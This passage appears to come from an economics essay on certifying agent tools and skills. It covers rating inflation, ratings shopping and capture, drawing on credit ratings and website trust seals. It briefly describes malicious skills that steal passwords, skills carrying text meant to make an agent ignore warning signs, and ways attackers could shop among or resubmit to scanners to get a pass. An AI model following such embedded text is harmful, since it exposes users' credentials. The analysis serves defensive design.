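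A certifier that cannot count on such pessimistic buyers may do better with a more informative test. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2023) identifies the test that guarantees a certifier the most income whichever beliefs buyers settle on. That test is noisy and has a continuous range of scores, and the certifier always charges for disclosing the score. According to *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026), a certifier can raise its guaranteed income further by splitting the evidence into pieces and selling them separately, and in the limit its tests reveal the true value.

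Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, the seller with quality 0.9 has nothing left after paying the fee. If a rival certifier offered exact results for a fee of 0.1, that seller could switch and keep 0.8. As the best sellers switched, the average quality of those still using the old certificate would fall, giving the next-best sellers a reason to switch too. But Dranove and Jin report that in theory only perfect competition brings full information, since certifiers with some market power still profit from vague grades. Competition also lets sellers look for the most lenient certifier.

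Today's tool directories do not fit Lizzeri's model well, because users infer little from a missing certificate. That would change if agents refused uncertified tools by default. Even a good tool would then reach nobody without a certificate, and a sole approved certifier could charge authors nearly everything they gain from reaching users. A platform that made certificates compulsory would need to control both the fee and the standard.

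In Lizzeri's model, sellers know their own quality exactly, but a tool's developer may be unaware of its flaws. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies a monopoly certifier whose sellers are only partly informed. The certifier offers contracts at several prices, and sellers reveal how confident they are by which one they choose. The certifier profits from making all of that confidence information public, but it holds back on tests that would discover something new. Confident sellers expect to do well in a test, so a cheap contract with an informative test would tempt them away from the expensive ones, and the certifier would have to lower its prices to keep them. In the paper's worked example, the certifier earns most by running no informative test at all. A certifier of this kind therefore has little reason to check agent tools for careless mistakes, which the developers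 themselves do not know about.

### Why badges tend to be pass or fail

Sometimes the seller chooses the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, assume that the seller does not know the product's quality at first, picks a test in private, and then decides whether to disclose the result. In their model, tests sometimes produce no result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none.

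Buyers settle on some price for a product with no disclosed test result. The seller discloses any result that would bring a higher price and hides the others, so the seller only needs to learn whether the product is worth more than that price. Finer detail about quality brings no extra income on average, so sellers will choose a simple pass/fail test if it is cheaper or more reliable.

Sellers will also choose a test that is too easy. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a fifth of tests produce no result. Working through the model with these numbers gives a pass mark of about 0.31, which is also the average quality of the products without a pass. Prices would follow quality most closely with a pass mark of about 0.57. If only 2% of tests produced no result, sellers would choose an even lower mark, about 0.12. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator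 could make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard. When testing is costly, a somewhat higher standard also saves money, because fewer sellers take the test.

Household appliances in the United States show the same pattern. *Coarse Grades* compares two energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which large appliances must carry, gives their exact energy use. The paper adds that certifiers like UL, whose labels are pass/fail, typically keep the exact results confidential.

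If tool authors can choose who tests their tools, a directory's "verified" badge will probably have a low bar. Buyers will not be able to tell a tool that barely passed from one that did very well. The directory can prevent much of this by choosing the scanner itself, setting the minimum standard, and showing the findings, scanner version and date beside the badge. It could also offer an optional, harder test. In an extension of the model, sellers with good news about their product choose harder tests to stand out.

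### The case for making the seller pay

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) argues that sellers should pay for certification. Its model has one seller, who knows the product's quality, and one buyer, who does not. Suppose half of all tools are good. A good tool is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $70 to make. A bad one is worth $20 and costs nothing to make. Without certification, the buyer would pay at most the average value of $60, so nobody would make a good tool. A test costs the certifier $5 and is always right.

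If the seller pays, the certifier can charge up to $30, the most a good seller can afford. A good seller buys the certificate and sells the tool for $100. A bad seller gains nothing from a test that would expose the tool, so it sells the tool uncertified for $20. The certificate is what economists call a signal. The buyer knows that a tool without one is bad, even if nobody has tested it, because a good seller would have had it tested.

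If the buyer pays, certification works as an inspection. A seller with a good tool asks a high price, and a seller with a bad one can bluff by asking the same. If buyers tested every expensive tool, bad sellers would stop bluffing and the tests would be a waste of money. If buyers never tested, every bad seller would bluff. So bad sellers sometimes bluff, and buyers sometimes test.

The certifier then profits from the buyer's doubt, because a buyer who is nearly sure of a tool will not pay to test it. If the certifier charged its cost of $5, a buyer who saw the high price could be 93% sure the tool was good. At the certifier's most profitable price, $18.75, 60% of sellers of bad tools ask the high price anyway, and the buyer is only 62.5% sure. About a fifth of all sales fall through because the buyer tests an expensive tool, finds it is bad and walks away, although both sides would have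 gained from a sale at, say, $10.

With these numbers, the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per tool when sellers pay and $7.86 when buyers pay. The total gain to everyone is also larger when sellers pay, at $22.50 against $17.86. Stahl and Strausz prove that both rankings hold generally in their model, as long as the certifier charges at least its costs. They cite the car industry, where the supplier requests about 80% of the tests on car modules. An earlier version of their paper, *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (2010), concludes more generally that the better-informed party should initiate certification.

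### Where the argument fails for agent tools

The argument assumes that the certifier always reports the truth. Stahl and Strausz think this is reasonable for car parts, because buyers eventually see which parts fail, and a dishonest certifier would lose its reputation and face liability. But a malicious tool may leave no trace. Someone whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with a skill installed months earlier, so a certifier could pass the skill carelessly without anyone noticing. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave bribery and manipulation out of their model, and accept that these could overturn its result.

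Even with an honest certifier, the signal is weak when authors are unpaid. The good seller in the example can afford $30 because the tool sells for $30 more than it cost to make, but the author of a free skill earns nothing from it. Many harmless tools will therefore go uncertified. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 tools are malicious, that half the authors of harmless tools decline to pay, and that no malicious author pays. Then 0.6% of uncertified tools would be malicious, compared with 0.3% of all tools. Someone who avoided every uncertified tool would reject about 166 harmless ones for each malicious one.

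A fee may not keep hostile authors away, because real tests miss some malicious tools. An attacker whose tool fails can pay again and resubmit it under another name. With a $100 fee and a 5% miss rate, certifying a malicious tool would cost about $2,000 on average, if each attempt had the same chance of passing. At the 71% miss rate that skill-vetter had on the harder benchmark, it would cost about $140. The criminals behind ClawHavoc used a password stealer that rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, so neither sum would necessarily deter them, but a $100 fee would deter many hobbyists. A higher fee drives away more honest authors, while a successful thief can still recover it.

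Anonymous authors can easily make repeated attempts at certification, because they have no reputation to lose and risk only the fee and an account. Certifiers could make this harder by checking who an author is before testing anything.

The argument depends on sellers knowing the quality of their own tools, so it doesn't apply well to careless authors. An author who has never checked a script for security flaws knows no more about them than a buyer does, and may know less than a company with a security team. Buyers therefore learn little about the tool from whether such an author buys a certificate.

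The argument fits best where an identifiable company earns money from its tool. A firm that sells a subscription through a plugin can afford a test, knows a good deal about its product and has customers to lose, so it is sensible to charge it for certification. Charging the developer of a free PDF skill would mostly reduce the number of certified skills.

### Buyers who do their own vetting

Many buyers cannot wait for a public certificate and want control over what their agents use. *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to keep a list of approved tools and block all others. For each tool, the organisation records the approved version, the permissions it needs, how sensitive its data is, and when the last review took place and expires. Remote servers get a stricter review because they connect the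 agent to systems outside the organisation's control.

The guidance warns against keeping the list only as a document, because agents can bypass it. For developers' machines, it describes a file of approved MCP servers that the agent software fetches at startup and typically again every 24 hours. If the organisation removes a server from the file, the software shuts down any installed copy. This gives the organisation a way to revoke approval, which the open skill format lacks. AWS recommends its own products for most of these steps, but the basic method doesn't depend on them.

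A firm that vets the tools it uses has no reason to rate them too favorably. It can also consider things that an outside certifier cannot know, such as which other tools its agents have and what data they handle. But firms that vet separately duplicate each other's work. If a thousand firms each spend ten hours reviewing the same server, they spend 10,000 hours, mostly finding out the same things, and they have to review it again when its author releases a new version.

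Sharing the results would save most of that effort, but each firm would prefer someone else to do the review. Let C be the cost of a review, n the number of users and v its value to each of them. The review is worth doing if

n × v > C,

but a user acting alone will pay for it only if v > C. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and is worth $2 to each of 5,000 users. Together they would gain $10,000, yet none of them would pay for it alone. A company that employs 800 of these users would gain $1,600 and might go ahead. The other 4,200 users benefit only if the company publishes what it found, and it has little to gain by doing so.

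A certifier could try to sell the result to all 5,000 for a dollar each, but a verdict on a tool fits in one line, and the first customer can post it online. Stahl and Strausz mention a similar explanation for a change in the credit-rating business. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead, possibly because photocopiers had made ratings easy to share. Buyers can also avoid paying by copying other buyers. Dranove and Jin give the example of diners who skip the restaurant guide and look for a long queue. Users of agent tools can look at download counts in the same way, but attackers can inflate those.

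Small users therefore depend on whatever reviews others choose to publish. A freelancer who runs an agent on a laptop may have as much to lose, relative to income, as a large firm, but has no security team. The freelancer also uses too few of the same tools as any one firm to rely on that firm's approved list. Tools that only individuals use may get no review at all.

### When to pool the cost

Pooled funding suits free tools with many users. The tools' authors cannot pay for a review, no single user gains enough from one to pay for it, and once it exists, other users can rely on it at no extra cost. A levy on agent companies could raise the money in proportion to how many users each company has. Spread over a million users, the $160,000 review of 100,000 tools would cost 16 cents per user. Under a levy, no author would pay the tester directly, which is also the idea behind paying auditors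 centrally.

Stahl and Strausz's own model supports subsidies in some cases. If buyers pay less for a test than it costs to carry out, testing by buyers can be better for society than testing by sellers. Occasional checks are then enough to stop bad sellers from bluffing, so the certifier doesn't have to test every good product. But this works only if sellers fear exposure. Spot checks wouldn't deter an attacker with a disposable account, so the public tester of a skill directory would still need to scan every skill.

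The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest combines public money with payments from buyers. In 2012 it earned €39.5 million from sales and received €3.5 million from the government. It used to order test products directly from manufacturers, but now buys them in shops because it found that manufacturers were manipulating the samples. A public certifier of agent tools could similarly install each tool through an ordinary user account, so that a remote server could not easily recognise the tester.

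Public funding can also change the choice of test. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) find that a profit-maximising certifier leaves some sellers uninformed about their own quality, so the market gets only partial information. They also show that a regulator that wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would prefer a less precise test. For agent tools, a rough check whose result reaches every user may be worth more than a thorough audit that few developers undergo and fewer publish.

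Funding certification through a levy would be politically difficult. Dranove and Jin cite an argument that disclosure laws face the same problem, because the benefits are spread thinly over millions of consumers while the costs fall on a few companies with a strong reason to resist. A public certifier would also waste money if it gave every tool the same attention, since many have hardly any users. It could scan every tool and use the number of users to decide which ones get human review. A fifteen-minute check at $100 an hour costs $25. If it is worth $2 to each user, it pays for itself once a tool has 13 users. At the same value per user, the $1,000 review pays for itself at 500 users.

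## Why certifiers become lenient: rating inflation and shopping

A certifier that depends on fees may not report what its test found, though most of the arguments about who should pay assume that it does. Rating inflation means giving better results than the evidence supports in order to win business. Ratings shopping means getting several assessments and showing buyers only the best, which can mislead them even when every certifier is honest. Economists developed much of the theory around the financial crisis of 2007–08, when bond-rating agencies downgraded tens of thousands of securities, many of which had held the top rating.

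### When a false pass pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a certifier, a seller and many buyers. The product is a bond that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good bond always pays, and a bad one sometimes defaults. The certifier's test is better than chance but sometimes wrong. Sophisticated buyers understand the certifier's incentives and discount its ratings accordingly. The other buyers are trusting and take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the results.

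The certifier announces its fee, runs the test, and shows the seller its proposed rating. The seller pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. The seller then sets a price, and buyers decide how much to buy. Credit rating agencies worked in much the same way, typically collecting their fee only if they issued the rating. No seller will pay to publish a bad rating, so a certifier that gives one earns nothing from the test.

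Only its reputation holds the certifier back. If a bond defaults, buyers learn whether the certifier lied about its test result. They forgive an honest mistake, but after a lie they ignore the certifier's ratings and it loses its future profits. A certifier with a bad test result in hand will therefore inflate the rating if

fee > chance of exposure × future profit lost.

Suppose a certifier earns $2,000 from a lenient pass and would lose $150,000 in future profit if exposed. Leniency is then profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below about 1.3%.

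The fee depends on what share of buyers are trusting. Suppose each buyer would pay $12 for an unrated product, and a trusting buyer would pay $20 for one with a good rating. Sophisticated buyers know the rating is inflated and won't pay the higher price. If 80% of buyers are trusting, the seller takes in an average of $16 per buyer with the rating and $12 without it. The rating is therefore worth $4 per buyer, and in a market of 500 buyers the certifier can charge $2,000 for it. If every buyer were trusting, the certifier could charge $4,000, and leniency would be profitable as long as the chance of exposure was no higher than 2.7%. If only 60% were trusting, the false rating would be worth nothing to the seller.

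Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in boom years, when few products fail and buyers check less. They also expect it for large sellers and regular customers, who bring in more fees. A more accurate test can increase or reduce inflation, because trusting buyers pay more for a rating they believe to be precise, but a false rating is also more likely to be exposed. In this model, a certifier that inflates ratings is worse than no certifier, because trusting buyers buy too much and sophisticated ones leave the market.

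A certifier of agent tools could easily face a very low chance of exposure. At the error rates measured for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, only about one flagged tool in 24 would be malicious, so a certifier could pass every flagged tool without the human check and rarely be wrong. With the fee and future profit above, skipping the check would be profitable unless buyers traced at least 32% of the malicious tools back to the certificate. Buyers are unlikely to manage that, because thefts by a tool are so hard to trace.

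### What competition changes

Two certifiers can serve buyers worse than one, even if both are honest. If each test is right 80% of the time, a single certifier passes a bad product 20% of the time. With two certifiers whose errors are independent, the seller of a bad product gets at least one pass 36% of the time. The seller can publish only the pass, and trusting buyers do not ask about the other rating. Bolton and colleagues prove that in their model two honest certifiers produce less total gain than one, even though two tests hold more information.

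Competition also affects the temptation to inflate. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so each certifier can charge less for a false one, but each also has a smaller business to lose. If the fee fell from $2,000 to $1,000 and the future profit from $150,000 to $75,000, leniency would still be profitable if the chance of exposure were below 1.3%. The two effects cancel out this way in a two-period version of the model, in which the value of a reputation comes from later sales. The number of certifiers then doesn't affect whether they inflate, and a single certifier always does better than two.

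The exception in the main model is that two honest certifiers are better than a single one that inflates ratings, so the case for a monopoly depends on something keeping the monopolist honest.

Lizzeri found that competition can instead lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn, but this result depends on buyers knowing each certifier's rule. Buyers who trust all certifiers equally will pay as much for a product that passed a lenient test as for one that passed a strict test, so sellers have no reason to prefer the strict certifier. Competition among certifiers of agent tools is therefore more likely to help if buyers can tell which badges are harder to earn.

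### Shopping among honest certifiers

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) shows that ratings can be too high on average even if no certifier lies. In its model, a seller can buy up to two private assessments of a product. Each is an honest estimate that may be too high or too low. After seeing the first, the seller decides whether to buy another, and then publishes both, one or neither.

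Hiding a poor rating makes the product look better, but publishing it can raise the price. Buyers dislike uncertainty and learn more from two ratings than from one, so they may pay more even though the second rating is a little lower. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the ratings differ. Certifiers tend to agree about a simple product, so the seller gains little by hiding a rating, but they can reach very different conclusions about a complex one, which makes it more profitable to publish only the best rating.

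Suppose certifiers score products out of 100 and their errors follow a bell curve. If scores for a simple product have a standard deviation of one point, the higher of two scores will be about half a point too high on average. For a complex product with a standard deviation of ten points, the higher of two scores will be 5.6 points too high on average, and the highest of three will be 8.5 points too high.

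With pass/fail results, the effect can be larger. If three laboratories each wrongly pass a malicious tool one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will reject it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so an author who shows only the best result gets a pass 49% of the time. If 0.3% of tools are malicious and every harmless tool passes, about 6 in 10,000 tools with a badge from a single assigned laboratory would be malicious. If authors shopped among three laboratories, about 15 in 10,000 would be.

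Adding certifiers can worsen this bias but cannot reduce it, and if competition makes tests cheaper, sellers will buy more of them. Sellers may even make a product more complex to get a wider spread of ratings. In the model, a seller who must publish every rating prefers a simple product instead. The bias does not grow with complexity forever, because sellers stop paying for ratings that are little better than guesses.

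Skill scanners often disagree, so the conditions for shopping already exist. At least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious could have shown a clean result from one of the three scanners in Koc and colleagues' data. The model treats disagreement as random, but much of the disagreement between these scanners comes from differences in what they look for. This makes shopping easier, because a skill's author can work out in advance which scanner will miss a particular attack. Where one scanner's verdicts vary between runs, as Tencent's did, an author can also shop by resubmitting the skill to the same scanner.

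Honest authors also have a good reason to shop. If a scanner wrongly flags a skill for using its own API key, a second opinion corrects the mistake. A ban on second opinions would therefore hurt many authors of harmless tools.

### Whether an agent is a trusting buyer

Neither model covers AI agents, so applying them here is an inference. An agent that installs any tool with a badge acts as a trusting buyer, even if its owner is sceptical. If a popular agent product accepted a certain badge by default, a large share of the market would become trusting at once. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, that would raise both the fee a certifier could charge for a false pass and its incentive to give one.

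An agent could also be the most sophisticated buyer in the market. Before installing a tool, it could read the full test report, check that the hash matches the file, and look for results from other certifiers. Few people would do this for a free PDF skill, but software can do it every time with little effort. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that buyers do not correct for hidden results. They expect that if buyers fully corrected for them, sellers would end up publishing everything, a process called unravelling. Not every agent would have to check. In the example with 500 buyers, a false rating is worth nothing once 40% of them recognize it as false.

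However, an agent can treat a missing result as a bad sign only if it has information about which tests the author took or could easily have taken. A malicious skill can also include text meant to get the agent to ignore warning signs. It would be safer for fixed rules in the agent's software to run the checks before the model reads anything the author wrote.

### What happened to credit ratings

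A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or other debts that a bank divides into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can receive the best rating, AAA, even when the loans are risky. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that in 2007 and 2008 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of CDOs and similar products, nearly a third of which had been AAA. This was partly due to honest error, because the agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

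Agencies also appear to have departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one agency's model output with its final ratings for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the share of a CDO that the agency rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported, and 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward. In the fifth of CDOs with the weakest model results, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6% of the CDO, but the agency gave it to 69.4%. The manager's experience and extra protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades later, which suggests that analysts were not adding useful information that the model lacked.

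The evidence on shopping is less clear. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied about 28,000 rated tranches to see whether those with a single rating did worse, as they would if sellers had hidden the others. After allowing for the type of product and its year of issue, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among AAA tranches, the gap between one rating and two was 13.8 points. Without those adjustments, tranches with one rating did better. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8% of them, compared with 21.8% of those with three. The adjusted results fit shopping, but more than 80% of all tranches had two or three ratings, so hidden ratings can account for only part of the collapse.

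Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, suggest another explanation, catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient rival. They examined 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two. Shopping alone would produce the opposite result, since a product that satisfied two independent agencies should have been safer. The finding also conflicts with that of Benmelech and Dlugosz, who looked at a wider range of products and whose data ended before many of the downgrades.

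The two agencies do not seem to have set their ratings independently. Across the 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues could compare assumptions, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would be linked differed by 57%. Yet they usually gave AAA ratings to tranches of the same size. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically adjusted its own result upward by 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted by 3.5%. Larger adjustments were again followed by more downgrades. Griffin and colleagues caution that catering and shopping overlap, because an agency is under pressure to cater only if the seller can go elsewhere.

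Competition had a similar effect on ordinary company bonds, where Moody's and S&P rated nearly every issue and sellers had little chance to shop. Becker and Milbourn (2010), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default, though the timing alone does not prove that Fitch was the cause. Results for government bonds are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, another rival, gained share. It also found signs that pressure from regulators makes agencies less prone to inflate ratings.

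### What happened to website trust seals

Website trust seals are closer to badges on agent tools, because the sellers were often small, the certificates were pass/fail and buyers rarely checked what they were based on. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied privacy seals from TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, which charged the websites they certified up to $7,999 and $7,000 a year respectively. He checked about half a million of the most visited websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated programs signed up at each site with a new email address and counted the messages that followed. The programs also installed any software on offer to check it for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

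| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine's members did better than average. Three of its 287 sites failed, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

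Edelman blames adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide are the most eager to be certified. If the test is easy, a site that installs spyware gains much more from a seal than a famous shop, which gains little. Reputable companies had helped found TRUSTe, and their presence gave the seal a value that later applicants could exploit. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures apply each site's later test result to earlier years, so they reflect which sites joined and can't show whether existing members got worse.

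TRUSTe seldom enforced its rules. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before being certified. That may well be true, but it doesn't address how certified sites behaved, which is what Edelman measured.

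A fairer objection is that the two tests measured different things. TRUSTe checked privacy policies and set no limits on software downloads, so a site could meet its standard and still distribute spyware. Some failures in the table therefore came from a narrow standard rather than inflation. Visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal probably did not know that it covered only privacy policies. A "verified" badge on an agent tool could also mislead people if it confirmed only the author's email address.

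Both certifiers took money from sellers, so payment by sellers cannot by itself explain why one did so much worse. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Because of this strictness, it built up a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

A badge is useful only if good tools get it more often than bad ones do. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A tool directory could easily repeat this test each year by comparing the share of tools with its badge among those that turned out to be malicious and among the rest.

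### Paying upfront and publishing every result

In the summer of 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch that sellers of complex products would pay upfront for the agencies' initial analysis, whatever the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, paying upfront removes the incentive to inflate ratings, because the certifier earns the same whether the product passes or fails.

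The protection is weaker when sellers come back. Suppose a company has ten more plugins to certify at $2,000 each and will go elsewhere if the first one fails. A false pass protects $20,000 of business, so if the certifier would lose $150,000 by being exposed, the false pass is profitable up to about a 13% chance of exposure. Bolton and colleagues also note that the agreement did not rule out further payments after the initial analysis. And a certifier that has already been paid may do as little work as possible. If sellers and buyers expect that, nobody will want the certificate, so someone needs to check the quality of the testing when fees are paid upfront.

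Upfront fees don't prevent shopping, because a seller can still pay for three tests and hide two. Bolton and colleagues would also require certifiers to publish every rating a seller had paid for, and they find that the two rules together give the best result their model allows. The gain could be large. In the example with three laboratories, a bad tool has a 49% chance of passing at least one test, which the seller can advertise, but less than a 1% chance of passing all three.

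Publishing test results can also hurt honest authors. If each laboratory wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless tools, as skill-vetter did with Qwen3.6, about 18% of harmless tools would fail at least one of three independent tests. Publishing the reasons for each result, along with the author's reply, would help buyers recognise these false alarms.

Sellers can also get around the rule. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, point out that informal advice is hard to distinguish from a rating, and that a small change to a product can make an unwelcome rating no longer apply. Both tricks are easier with agent tools. Tool authors can run open-source scanners privately, where nobody can make them publish the results, and changing one character gives a file a new hash. A directory could tie test results to the author's verified identity and keep the full history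 public, but that history would still omit tests run in private.

Taking the choice of certifier away from the seller avoids much of this. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest a regulated monopoly that rates every product exactly once, though they accept a monopoly has less reason to be accurate. Bolton and colleagues consider making every seller buy ratings from both certifiers, which works equally well in their model. A tool directory can similarly run the same scanners on every submission and show all the results. Tool authors could still take a rejected tool to a more lenient directory.

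None of these rules would necessarily stop catering. Of the CDO capital that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% received AAA from both, so publishing all the ratings would have revealed little disagreement. The agencies differed in their assumptions and in the adjustments they made afterwards. Griffin and colleagues therefore want agencies to publish their assumptions, data, methods and fees, and above all any departure from the model. For agent tools, the equivalent would be to publish each scanner's original findings next to the final verdict and record who overruled a finding and why.

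## How certifiers are captured, and what has prevented it

A certifier that inflates ratings does so to win fees from any seller. A captured certifier favours particular sellers, or a whole industry, because of something other than the ordinary fee, such as a secret payment or a job its staff hope to get. A remedy for inflation may therefore do nothing about capture. Charging a flat fee upfront removes the certifier's reason to sell easy passes, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from taking a bribe. Sellers can even capture a public body that charges no fees.

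### Routes to capture

Side payments need not be in cash. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which certified false accounts for the energy company Enron and allegedly received lucrative contracts for other work in return. Sometimes the certifier and its clients both prefer a poor test. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. The laboratory was saving money, and the meat producers knew its procedures were sloppy.

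A certifier that depends on a few large clients can be captured without any secret deal, and this kind of capture overlaps with rating inflation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Audit rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the leading AI developers, suggests that such a low limit may be unworkable in a field with so few clients. A tool certifier that got most of its work from one directory would have a similar problem.

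An intermediary can influence a certifier as much as a large client can. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who rubber-stamped the results, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Many of the documents involved were SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects data. Corporate Compliance Insights describes an allegation that 493 of 494 such reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors. Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026). If the allegations are true, a buyer who asked a plugin company for its SOC 2 report would have had little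 chance of noticing the copying, which is visible only when many reports are compared.

Auditors may also go easy on a company they used to work for or hope to join. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Few people have the necessary skills, so the proposal would let recent employees of an AI company do narrow technical work on its audit, but not lead it. Many AI experts also hold shares in the leading companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they audit and require other members of the team to disclose theirs. The conflict is most extreme when the seller and the certifier are the same firm. In 2002 Sony Pictures was fined $325,000 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. A platform that certifies tools competing with its own has a milder conflict of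 the same kind.

Finally, an industry can capture the standard, and bad products may then pass even if every tester applies it honestly. If the companies that run tool directories wrote the security standard for those directories, they could leave out expensive checks, such as running each tool with decoy accounts. No one could tell from the certificates alone whether a limit was lax or test results were false, because both produce many narrow passes.

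### When honesty pays better than a bribe

Strausz asks when a certifier's reputation is enough to prevent capture. In his model, a new seller arrives each period with one product, whose value to buyers is between 0 and 1. The certifier can test the product at cost c and certify its exact value for a fee p. Before testing, it can instead offer the seller a top certificate in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true value when they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust the certifier again.

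If the certifier is honest, only sellers with a product worth at least 2p pay for a certificate. The others sell without one for p, the average value of uncertified products. A false top certificate would raise that price to 1, so the largest bribe these sellers would pay is 1 − p. The certifier stays honest if

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p).

The left side is the present value of all future profit from honest work. The certifier expects to earn (1 − 2p)(p − c) in each period, and δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth now. The right side is what the largest bribe is worth to the certifier. If the seller and the certifier are one firm, as at Sony, λ is 1. λ is lower if the bribe must be indirect, such as a contract for other work.

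Suppose the best tool is worth $100, testing costs nothing and λ is 1. At a fee of $25, half of all sellers buy a certificate, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per period. The largest bribe is $75, so the certifier stays honest if its future business is worth at least six periods' profit, which requires a δ of about 0.86. At a fee of $5, it would earn $4.50 per period and could get a bribe of up to $95, so its future business would have to be worth about 21 periods' profit.

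High fees help prevent capture because they give the certifier more to lose. They also leave more good tools uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified tools and reduces what a seller gains from a false certificate. Strausz finds that the fee that best protects against capture is higher than a monopoly's profit-maximising fee. In this example the difference is small, since raising the fee from $25 to $29 lowers the requirement only from 6 periods' profit to 5.8. A fee close to the cost of testing is a greater danger.

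In the model, certifiers are more likely to stay honest when there are few of them, for a similar reason. If two certifiers shared the market equally at a fee of $25, each would earn $6.25 per period, but the largest bribe would still be $75. Each would then need future business worth 12 periods of profit. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave a single certifier, which charges the lowest fee at which it can stay honest. The same reasoning explains why sellers use outside certifiers at all, since a certifier with many clients stands to lose all their future fees, while bribes come from one seller at a time.

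In practice, having few certifiers has not been enough to make certification reliable. Three agencies dominated credit ratings before the financial crisis, and their ratings still proved badly wrong. Duflo and colleagues likewise conclude from recent US history that even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

Reputation is weaker still as a protection against malicious tools. In the model, the product's price limits the bribe, but an attacker's gain doesn't depend on that price. Suppose a false certificate brings a free wallet tool 2,000 users, and its author steals $5,000 from one in a hundred. The certificate is then worth $100,000 to the author, a thousand times a $100 fee. A certifier with $150,000 of future profit at stake should refuse a $100,000 bribe if exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is only one in two, the expected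 loss is $75,000 and taking the bribe is profitable. An attacker with many tools could also offer one payment for all of them, and the ClawHavoc campaign involved 335 skills. Bribing a single reviewer might be cheaper, because the reviewer risks a job and not the firm's future profit.

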